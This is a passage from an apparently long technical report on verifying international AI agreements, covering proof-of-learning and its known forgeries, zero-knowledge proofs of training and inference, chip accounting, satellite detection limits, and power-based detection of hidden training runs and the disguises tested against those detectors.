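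Forgers can also exploit the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and a thief steals a finished model whose weights are a distance of 10 from a random starting point. The thief records 2,000 evenly spaced points on the straight line from the starting point to the stolen weights, and claims a learning rate so low that each step barely moves the weights. Each recorded state is 0.005 from the one before it, so every step passes the test even though the thief did no training.

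A verifier could reject implausibly low learning rates, but within months Zhang and colleagues (2021) had a better forgery. They slightly changed the training data until an ordinary training step led from one invented checkpoint to the next, which took much less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reported further weaknesses.

Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that each AI chip occasionally store a hash of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that led to the same weights. This would prevent the developer from inventing checkpoints afterwards. However, inspectors would have to trust the chips' firmware to record the hashes, and they would still need a way to recognise a forged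 transcript.

Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data to detect forged transcripts. The developer hands over its data, code and checkpoints. It must also have fixed its random seed in advance, in a way the verifier can check, so that it can't choose starting weights to suit a false history. The verifier can also use the fact that models temporarily overfit to data they have just seen. A checkpoint should do unusually well on the batches the log lists just before it, and if it doesn't, the developer probably trained on something else.

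These tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But they are statistical, and a developer that knows them can design its data and code to pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists detecting code and data built to fool partial recomputation as an open research problem.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Setting ε to zero would defeat the straight-line forgery, but honest developers would fail the test too, because computers round their results, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, holds only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258.

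A chip divides a long sum among many threads and combines the partial sums in whatever order they finish, so the rounding differs from run to run. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, FP32, which makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it. The next training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the gap between runs can grow.

Developers can avoid this by fixing the order of every operation, but training then runs more slowly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Most of the delay comes from one part of the backward pass, which takes 23 to 82 per cent longer, with the largest increases for long texts.

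The performance loss is greater when several chips share the work of a single layer (tensor parallelism). The chips then have to add up partial results across their connections, and the available settings that fix the order of addition reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

Verification is harder still on a different brand of chip, because each design adds and rounds in its own way. Libraries of reproducible operations can help, but they are slow. Verde, a system that compares the results of several machines, uses one such library. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that this library slows 32-bit inference (running a finished model) on a single chip by 58 to 98 per cent. Verde also needs at least one of the machines to be run honestly.

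### How many steps must the verifier check?

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the logged steps are false. One random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The verifier therefore catches at least one false step with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

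If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a verifier who checks k steps at random has a 0.99^k chance of finding no false step. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, 0.99^k must be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, which means 299 checks. The number is the same for a run of ten thousand steps or ten million. In a run of a million steps, the verifier would repeat only 0.03 per cent of the work.

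As with *OVIG*, the developer has to seal its log before the verifier chooses the steps. If the developer derived the sample from a hash of its own log, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, it could keep changing one salt until it escaped detection. With a 5 per cent chance of escape each time, this would take about 20 attempts on average. Making 4,605 checks solves this by reducing the chance of escape to about 10^−20 per attempt.

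Random checks are much weaker against a single false step. A developer could log an honest run for 600,000 steps, then swap in a different model's weights and continue honestly from there. If the log has a million steps, 299 random checks would find the false step only 0.03 per cent of the time. Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest weight changes, where such a jump should show up, but a forger who knows this can spread the jump over many smaller steps.

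Hardware faults can make an honest developer fail verification. Chips occasionally make silent errors, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at between 100 and 1,000 in a run of about ten million chip-hours. If 1,000 errors each spoiled a different step in a million-step run, 299 exact checks would find at least one bad step about 26 per cent of the time. A verifier that tolerates a few such mismatches lets a dishonest developer hide a few false steps among them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell hardware errors from deliberate false steps.

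### Proving a step without revealing it

To recompute the sampled steps, the verifier needs the developer's weights, data and code for those steps. Few developers would hand these to a foreign government. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could instead run each sampled step itself and show that the sealed inputs lead to the sealed output.

To build such a proof, the developer rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, called constraints, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The numbers belong to a finite field, where arithmetic is done with remainders, like the mod 23 sums in the toy examples. Even one multiplication takes several constraints, and proving each constraint takes far more work than doing the multiplication.

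The measured costs of three systems, ZKML, zkLLM and VeriLoRA, show how far this was from a full training run.

| System | What it proved | Model | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One inference | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds | 128 virtual CPU cores |
| zkLLM | One forward pass | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a small batch | OPT, 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |

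At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a million training steps would take one A100 about eight years. Those steps would also be much smaller than those in a frontier run, because VeriLoRA fine-tunes a model by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a run that kept ten thousand chips busy for 116 days would need the same chips for about 159,000 years.

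Another obstacle is that the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. These systems work in finite fields, which have no rounding, so they first convert the model's numbers into scaled whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that the chips carried out a specific sequence of operations.

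### A design for a whole run

Their own design tries to avoid both problems. It checks the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic, but only in small random samples. It works in five stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that seals the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification. The specification describes a full training step, including each layer's operations, the number formats, the way the chips exchange data, and the random seeds. The verifier then picks random items from the sealed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one complete step on them. Because the verifier picks the items after the sealing, the developer can't prepare this step in advance.
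2. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results for every layer. The developer publishes these in a chain of hashes. A model with 126 layers, such as Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, would produce 756 roots per step.
3. A device on the cables between servers (a network tap) hashes the data passing through. Without this independent record, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that the cluster never performed.
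4. The verifier signs the latest entry in the chain, which freezes everything before it, and then reveals a random seed. The seed selects a step, an intermediate result within it, and the individual numbers to examine. The developer loads the weights for that step and runs it again. Keeping the weights for the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and for older steps the developer has to replay the run from a saved checkpoint.
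5. The developer gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program and proves that the program accepted them. The program compares the numbers with the published roots and, where relevant, the network record, then repeats the sampled operations. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and doesn't see the weights, the data or the specification.

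The checking program saves work mainly on matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in training. Freivalds' algorithm can check a claimed product AB = C without redoing the multiplication, by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then C has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), and with r = (1, 2), both A(Br) and Cr equal (8, 18). If the developer had claimed an 8 in place of the 7, Cr would have been (8, 20), which doesn't match A(Br).

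With floating-point numbers, however, the two sides add in different orders and round differently, so a correct matrix product can fail the check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check individual entries. One typical multiplication in Llama 3.1 produces about 34 million entries, each a sum of 16,384 products. They estimate 90 constraints per product and assume that one GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) can prove a million constraints a second. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs would then need more than 13 hours to prove every entry of a multiplication that a single GPU can perform in a few milliseconds. The same cluster could prove 4,605 random entries in about seven seconds.

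By the sampling formula, checking 4,605 entries of a false result is almost certain to expose it if at least 1 per cent of all its entries are wrong. If only one in a million is wrong, the chance of detection falls to about 0.5 per cent. A developer that invented a whole step would be caught easily, but one that made a few careful changes might not be.

A proof can also enforce a cap. The developer seals a limit at the start, say 10^26 operations, and each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total:

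F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ 10^26

If every step takes 4 × 10^19 operations, the developer can produce valid proofs for at most 2.5 million steps. The limit applies to the proofs, not the chips, so the developer can keep training without producing proofs.

Claims about data work in a similar way. The verifier selects random entries from the sealed dataset, and the checking program runs a public classifier on them without revealing their contents. Suppose the developer claims less than 1 per cent of its data is about virology. If the classifier flags none of 299 entries, the claim holds with 95 per cent confidence, provided the classifier is accurate. If it flags any, the design uses a statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality. With 50 flagged entries out of 10,000, the developer could claim a share below 1.8 per cent at the same confidence.

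All these claims could be true and still mislead. For example, a developer could train on text generated by a larger model that it never declared. The log would be accurate and the total correct for the declared run, but the total would leave out the computation used to train the larger model and generate the text.

### How firm are the estimates?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million budget. Fixing the order of operations accounts for 1.6 to 8.2 percentage points, hashing for 0.5 to 1.5, and storage for less than 0.1.

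These are design estimates, since nobody has built the full system. The overhead figure for fixing the order comes from a model about one-sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The hashing figure assumes an optimised program, whereas the tested version added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. The total also leaves out tensor parallelism, which would add more overhead until someone writes faster code to fix the order of its sums.

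The 500,000-fold estimate is for proving training with existing methods, while the 2–10 per cent covers only the extra work that the developer does during training and excludes producing the proofs. Under the paper's assumptions, proving one whole step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, even with sampled entries. Proving 299 whole steps would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than a fifth of the roughly ten million that the paper assumes for the run.

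Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect verification to use only a fraction of a per cent of the training budget with a mixture of challenges, so most challenges must examine much less than a whole step. Checking a single layer takes about 58 GPU-hours, so 299 such checks would use less than 0.2 per cent of the run's compute. These checks give good protection against wholesale invention but much less against small changes. If a developer falsified just one of the 126 layers in 1 per cent of the steps, the 299 checks would catch it only about 2 per cent of the time.

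The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. The schedule depends on solving 13 open problems, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If that fails for a fundamental reason, the protocol will need a new design.

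The verifier also needs an agreed way to match the network record to the numbers in the log, because the bytes on a cable are often partial sums in a layout that depends on software settings. The tap records only traffic between servers, so it misses the data that chips inside one server (a node) exchange over separate links.

The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token (a word or part of a word). Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The specification can't list the router's choices in advance, so the developer would have to seal and prove them at every step.

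Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because the model generates its own training data by making attempts that are then scored. The proof would have to cover the attempts and the scoring as well as the weight updates. California's 10^26 threshold includes reinforcement learning, so even a perfect proof of the initial run might leave out a large part of the total compute. Runs spread over several data centres would also require extending the proof.

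### What the verifier still has to trust

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name three trust anchors: the sealed specification, the Merkle roots published during training, and the network record. In practice, the verifier also relies on the proof system and on its own random choices.

| What the verifier relies on | What the developer could do if it failed |
|---|---|
| Sealed specification, dataset and starting weights | Change its account of the procedure or the data after the run |
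| Merkle roots published during training | Invent intermediate results to suit each challenge |
| Record of traffic between servers | Publish consistent hashes for a run that the cluster never performed |
| Virtual machine, checking program and hash functions | Prove false statements |
| Secret, random choice of what to check | Do honest work only where the verifier will look |

The network record is the only evidence independent of the developer's account, and it depends on hardware. In the stronger version, the verifier installs and owns a passive tap. This avoids trusting the AI chips, but the developer must be confident that its secrets won't leak through the tap. In the weaker version, the developer uses programmable network cards that sign their own records. These are easier to install in existing clusters, but the verifier must trust the cards' maker and firmware, so this version needs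 trusted chips.

### Why proving inference is easier

Proofs about finished models have advanced much faster. In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still described systems for proving language-model inference as early-stage infrastructure. That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's creators include Chiesa and Fenzi, whose results on composable proofs cover the same hash-based family.

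FlashProve lets a provider publish a commitment to a model's weights and then prove that those weights produced a particular reply. A customer could use it to detect whether the provider had quietly switched to a cheaper model or an intruder had altered the reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. The proving speed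 depends on handling many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports about 17 tokens per second for a single request.

*FlashProve-Next* notes several limits of the prototype, which makes the model's basic dimensions public and uses whole-number arithmetic on weights compressed to 4 bits. The prototype also requires the provider to choose each token by a fixed rule or from a fixed random seed, so that the reply is reproducible. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that a false claim about a single request would not pass. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

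Even at 70 to 95 times the normal computation, proving every operation in a 116-day training run would keep the same chips busy for 22 to 30 years. That is far less than 159,000 years, and proving a small sample would be practical. But the estimate is optimistic for training, because FlashProve proves only forward passes, and a training proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight updates.

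Another difficulty is that the weights change after every training step. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and can then use that commitment for about 16 million requests. Making a new commitment after each of a million steps would take about 74 years on one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by hashing results as the chips produce them and proving only the parts that the verifier selects.

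Rounding also matters more in training than in serving a model. A provider can serve the whole-number version of its model, so that the proof and the reply come from the same calculation. A developer that trained in whole numbers to make its proofs easier would have to change its training method, and might get a worse model.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that verifying training is arguably harder technically, but points out that it would let some training continue under agreed limits. Inference proofs and training proofs also establish different facts. FlashProve can show that a sealed set of weights produced a reply, but not which data or how much compute produced the weights. A disclosure pledge that covers the model customers actually use would need both types of proof, plus a third showing that the served weights are a faithful compression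 of those the run produced.

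## Can a developer prove that it did not train?

A proof of training covers a run the developer declared. To show that it kept to a pause or a cap, the developer must also show that it did no forbidden training anywhere else.

Suppose a developer declares cluster 1 and gives the verifier everything about it, including logs, zero-knowledge proofs and power readings. The developer may also have a cluster 2 that the verifier can't see, which could be off or training a large model. Cluster 1 runs the same programs on the same data in both cases, so the verifier's evidence is the same. A verifier that accepts an honest developer's pledge 99 per cent of the time will therefore accept a dishonest developer's pledge just as often.

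Stronger proofs would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the proofs work. The verifier needs evidence from outside cluster 1, such as a sales record for cluster 2's chips, the heat they give off, or a report from someone who works there. Moving the new model to cluster 1 might make the verifier suspicious, but the developer could keep and use it on cluster 2. Verifying any pledge to pause or cap training therefore requires an account of all the chips that could be used to break it.

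### Accounting for every chip

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: registering new chips as they leave the factory, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and stopping anyone from using monitored chips to break the agreement.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and enter its final location in a registry. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because many data centres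 don't train AI.

Chips sold before an agreement are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the buildings that house about 3 million of them, or 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

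Declared sites need inspectors. AMC Insights (2026) found that 95 per cent of past treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors, while 47 per cent of those among many countries used inspectors from an institution. Many countries would find it hard to coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

Finding undeclared sites requires methods that work without the operator's permission, mainly satellite imagery. The best visual clue is the cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites.

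| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A much larger building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor condensers | A 12-metre container with air conditioning |

One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical detection limit at roughly 10 MW. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

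Electricity records are of limited help. A constant 10 MW load distinguishes a site from most commercial customers, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A site that draws 0.1 MW looks like millions of medium-sized businesses.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

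### What a hidden site could train

An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 H100s perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18

operations a second. They would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^26 in about 289 days. During a six-month pause, a site at the edge of what satellites can find could complete a run of 6 × 10^25 operations.

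Whether such a site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four give numbers: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current AI in use.

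| Proposal | Forbids training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |

Some of the proposals also limit a cluster's speed. Miotti and colleagues would forbid clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, which is the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the satellite limit. They would require a licence for any above 10^17, which 100 H100s in a container can reach. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

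A compute limit meant to prevent particular capabilities has to fall over time, because better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as the limit falls. Monitoring known chips depends much less on the size of the site.

### Switching known chips off

The simplest evidence that a known cluster isn't training is that it has no power. An operator can cut the supply to a whole building from one point, and inspectors can check that it stays off. Cutting the power also stops every permitted use of the chips, which makes a long pause expensive.

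Shutting down data centres may be the only robust option for now. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing them and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better technical tools would then let the data centres reopen.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for such tools. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. This would be quick to set up, but the inspectors would see many of the secrets that other methods are designed to protect. They would learn about a hidden site only if it left some trace in the company they were inspecting.

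### How much work can a power meter rule out?

A verifier could leave the chips on and put a meter on the power cable. Every operation uses energy, so total energy should limit total computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is, using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending partly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The hidden work that used the least energy, in an 8-bit format, added only 0.51 picojoules per operation.

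Suppose the declared work fills a share h of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The verifier has to allow for the expensive case, so if the work was really cheap, up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation could have powered something else. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power and other overheads adds the equivalent of 0.132 picojoules per operation at full speed. As a multiple of the chip's 16-bit capacity, the hidden work can therefore be at most

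(1.09h + 0.132) / 0.51

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The 8-bit format runs twice as fast as the 16-bit format, so this second limit is 2(1 − h). The two limits meet at about h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the most the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic.

This worst case is pessimistic because no schedule is likely to reach every extreme at once, and because the 0.51 figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does not train a model. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity.

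If the verifier reruns the declared work to measure the resources it actually uses, the bound falls to 34 per cent. However, the verifier must also know the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to observe it independently. Without that, the bound stays near 100 per cent. Assuming that hidden work uses at least as many resources per operation as the measured language-model layers lowers the bound to 7.1 per cent, and a tighter estimate of overheads lowers it to 5.9 per cent. Even at 5.9 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have spare capacity equal to 5,900 chips.

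### Recognising training from its signals

A verifier who can't measure how much hidden work there is may still recognise its type. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results. This gives the building's power use a regular rhythm that inference lacks.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated data, the detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of inference recordings. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs over a day.

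In small experiments, that disguise increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 per cent. If the increase were similar at a larger scale, the 29-day run above would take between 56 and 106 days. The detector has not yet been tested on power data from a real multi-chip facility, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm.

Measurements closer to the chip show more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the weights, which causes a brief dip in current.

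Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways to disguise training as inference, and tested each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. It caught 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, which mixed occasional small updates into a stream of inference. Adding a test for the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

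Chips' built-in readings can also help detect training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across 1,404 runs, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the most difficult disguises that were new to it.

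About 3 per cent of the non-training samples also triggered the classifier, so a single check of 10,000 honest chips would produce roughly 300 false flags. Because the operator controls the software that reports the readings, a verifier can rely on the readings only if the chip protects them from tampering.

### Checking for anything undeclared

A classifier may fail on a disguise that its designers didn't anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of training. It learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else.

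Kimpson clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data over several days. The test model was a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Other recordings captured ordinary training and training disguised in five ways, such as by alternating it with inference.

The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each one by how little it resembled declared work. It learned to do this from one set of declared recordings. The threshold was set so that 5 per cent of the windows in a separate set exceeded it. When the system ran continuously, it raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

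The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay was three seconds.

The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle at the time, as it was for most of those hours. Only about 28 minutes were declared inference, too little to rule out six false alarms an hour during inference. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, inspectors of a 10,000-chip site would get about 1,100 an hour, unless they could combine the signals.

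The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one type of work, the mistake is obvious. Without a recording of idling, for example, the system was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time.

A dishonest operator can cause a less obvious failure by training during the recording session. The recordings that set the threshold contained 340 windows. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, the system stopped detecting the disguised run that most resembled inference. The added windows made up just over 5 per cent of the enlarged set, so the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. Declared work set off fewer alarms than before, and the system still flagged ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test.

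Training activity in the other set of recordings did similar damage. When it made up 7 per cent of the data the software learned from, the software missed every window of an ordinary training run.

Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. Kimpson also recommends recording on several days, because a reference recorded in one short session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors should then test the system with training that closely resembles the declared work.

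An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, since non-AI work and training runs that discard every update also set it off. The experiment also does not show how the method would perform on a large cluster or against an operator who adapts to it. Kimpson did not test the mixture of small updates and inference that was hardest for the other classifiers to detect.

### Restricting communication and memory

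A verifier could make training impractical on known chips instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a model together exchange gradients, which are large sets of corrections to the weights, while chips that only run a model mostly send and receive text.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests removing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and limiting each rack to about 100 kilobytes a second. Inference could continue under this limit. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 with computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s, which is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for a rack of 100 H100s. But sending 10 gigabytes of gradients would take 28 hours, and a large training run needs thousands of such exchanges.

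Developers can reduce this traffic. Google has trained copies of a model separately and merged them only occasionally, which cut the number of exchanges about 2,000-fold with little loss of quality. Compression can shrink each exchange about 100-fold. Reinforcement learning is even harder to restrict, because most of the work is inference, used to generate and score attempts. A developer could do the inference on its declared chips and calculate the updates at a small hidden site.

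The essay assumes that a country might hide 5 per cent of its compute, about the same share as the million unaccounted-for chips. It argues that any one of three further measures would then probably slow training substantially:

- **Occupancy proofs.** The verifier reruns a sample of declared requests, measures how much computation or memory they need, and compares the total with the cluster's capacity. The declared work must account for more than 95 per cent. Otherwise the spare capacity on known chips would be worth more to a cheat than the hidden site.
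- **Memory wipes.** Each chip fills its memory with random-looking data that takes time to generate. The verifier then asks for pieces of it, which the chip can return quickly only if it has stored them. A rack of 100 chips may have 19,200 gigabytes of memory, so a one-gigabyte model could hide in 0.005 per cent of it. The wipes would have to happen every few minutes, but reloading even a three-gigabyte undeclared model at 100 kilobytes a second would take more than eight hours.
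- **More exact recomputation.** The verifier reruns a sample of the outputs to check that they came from the permitted model. Existing prototypes leave about 1 per cent of the traffic unexplained, which could carry hidden data. That share would have to fall below 0.01 per cent.

The essay estimates that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around these measures, or less if AI did much of the research. It originally said that none of the three was obviously feasible at short notice, but a later note is more optimistic, especially about recomputation and memory proofs.

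### Only inference, or verified training?

These methods are simplest to apply if an agreement forbids all training on monitored chips. Lui calls this inference-only verification and describes growing interest in it. *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development, proposes starting with this approach and adding verified training later.

Supporters of this approach can point to practical advantages. The verifier needs a list of permitted models but doesn't have to examine anyone's training methods. Any sign of training is a reason to investigate, and strict limits on communication do little harm to permitted work. People could also keep using existing AI systems during a pause.

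Lui warns against relying almost entirely on inference-only verification but does not oppose it. Letting some training continue might make an agreement easier to accept. But the verifier would then have to establish which run was in progress and whether it followed the rules, not just detect that training was happening.

Inference may also not stay harmless. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty says it was not obvious that AI systems in August 2025 were capable enough for their inference to do much to advance superintelligence. It predicts that monitoring will be harder the longer capabilities advance before a treaty begins. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a ban that covers only training could leave them free to design better algorithms for use after the ban ends or at a hidden site.

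*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that in either case, broad measures such as a model's total training compute, or the division of a cluster's time between training and inference, reveal too little to prevent covert development. More specific rules need tools designed to check them. Amodo, a company that builds such tools, gives three examples of claims to check in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that a cluster performs only inference, that it runs a particular model that has passed safety tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools work for only one of these claims, so Amodo is asking governments and companies which claims matter most.

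A cap could apply to a model's performance instead of its compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a common limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour more reliably. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this useful but weaker than other options, because developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text poorly. Like a compute cap, a perplexity limit would also require verifiers to account for hidden chips, since they can't test a model they don't know exists.

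## What does trusted hardware add, and who has to trust it?

Power meters and current probes measure a chip's activity from outside. A chip could also record its own work or block forbidden work, which would save the verifier much of the effort of measuring it, but then somebody has to trust the chip. Cryptographers have studied what that trust makes possible by treating hardware as another setup assumption.

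### Tokens that nobody can open

In *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware*, Katz (2007) imagines a party that writes a program, seals it in a small device called a token, and gives the token to someone else. The recipient can send the token inputs and read its outputs but can't learn anything more about the program. Katz proved that two parties who exchange such tokens can build composable commitments without a reference string, a key registry or helpers, assuming that a problem related to discrete logarithms is hard.

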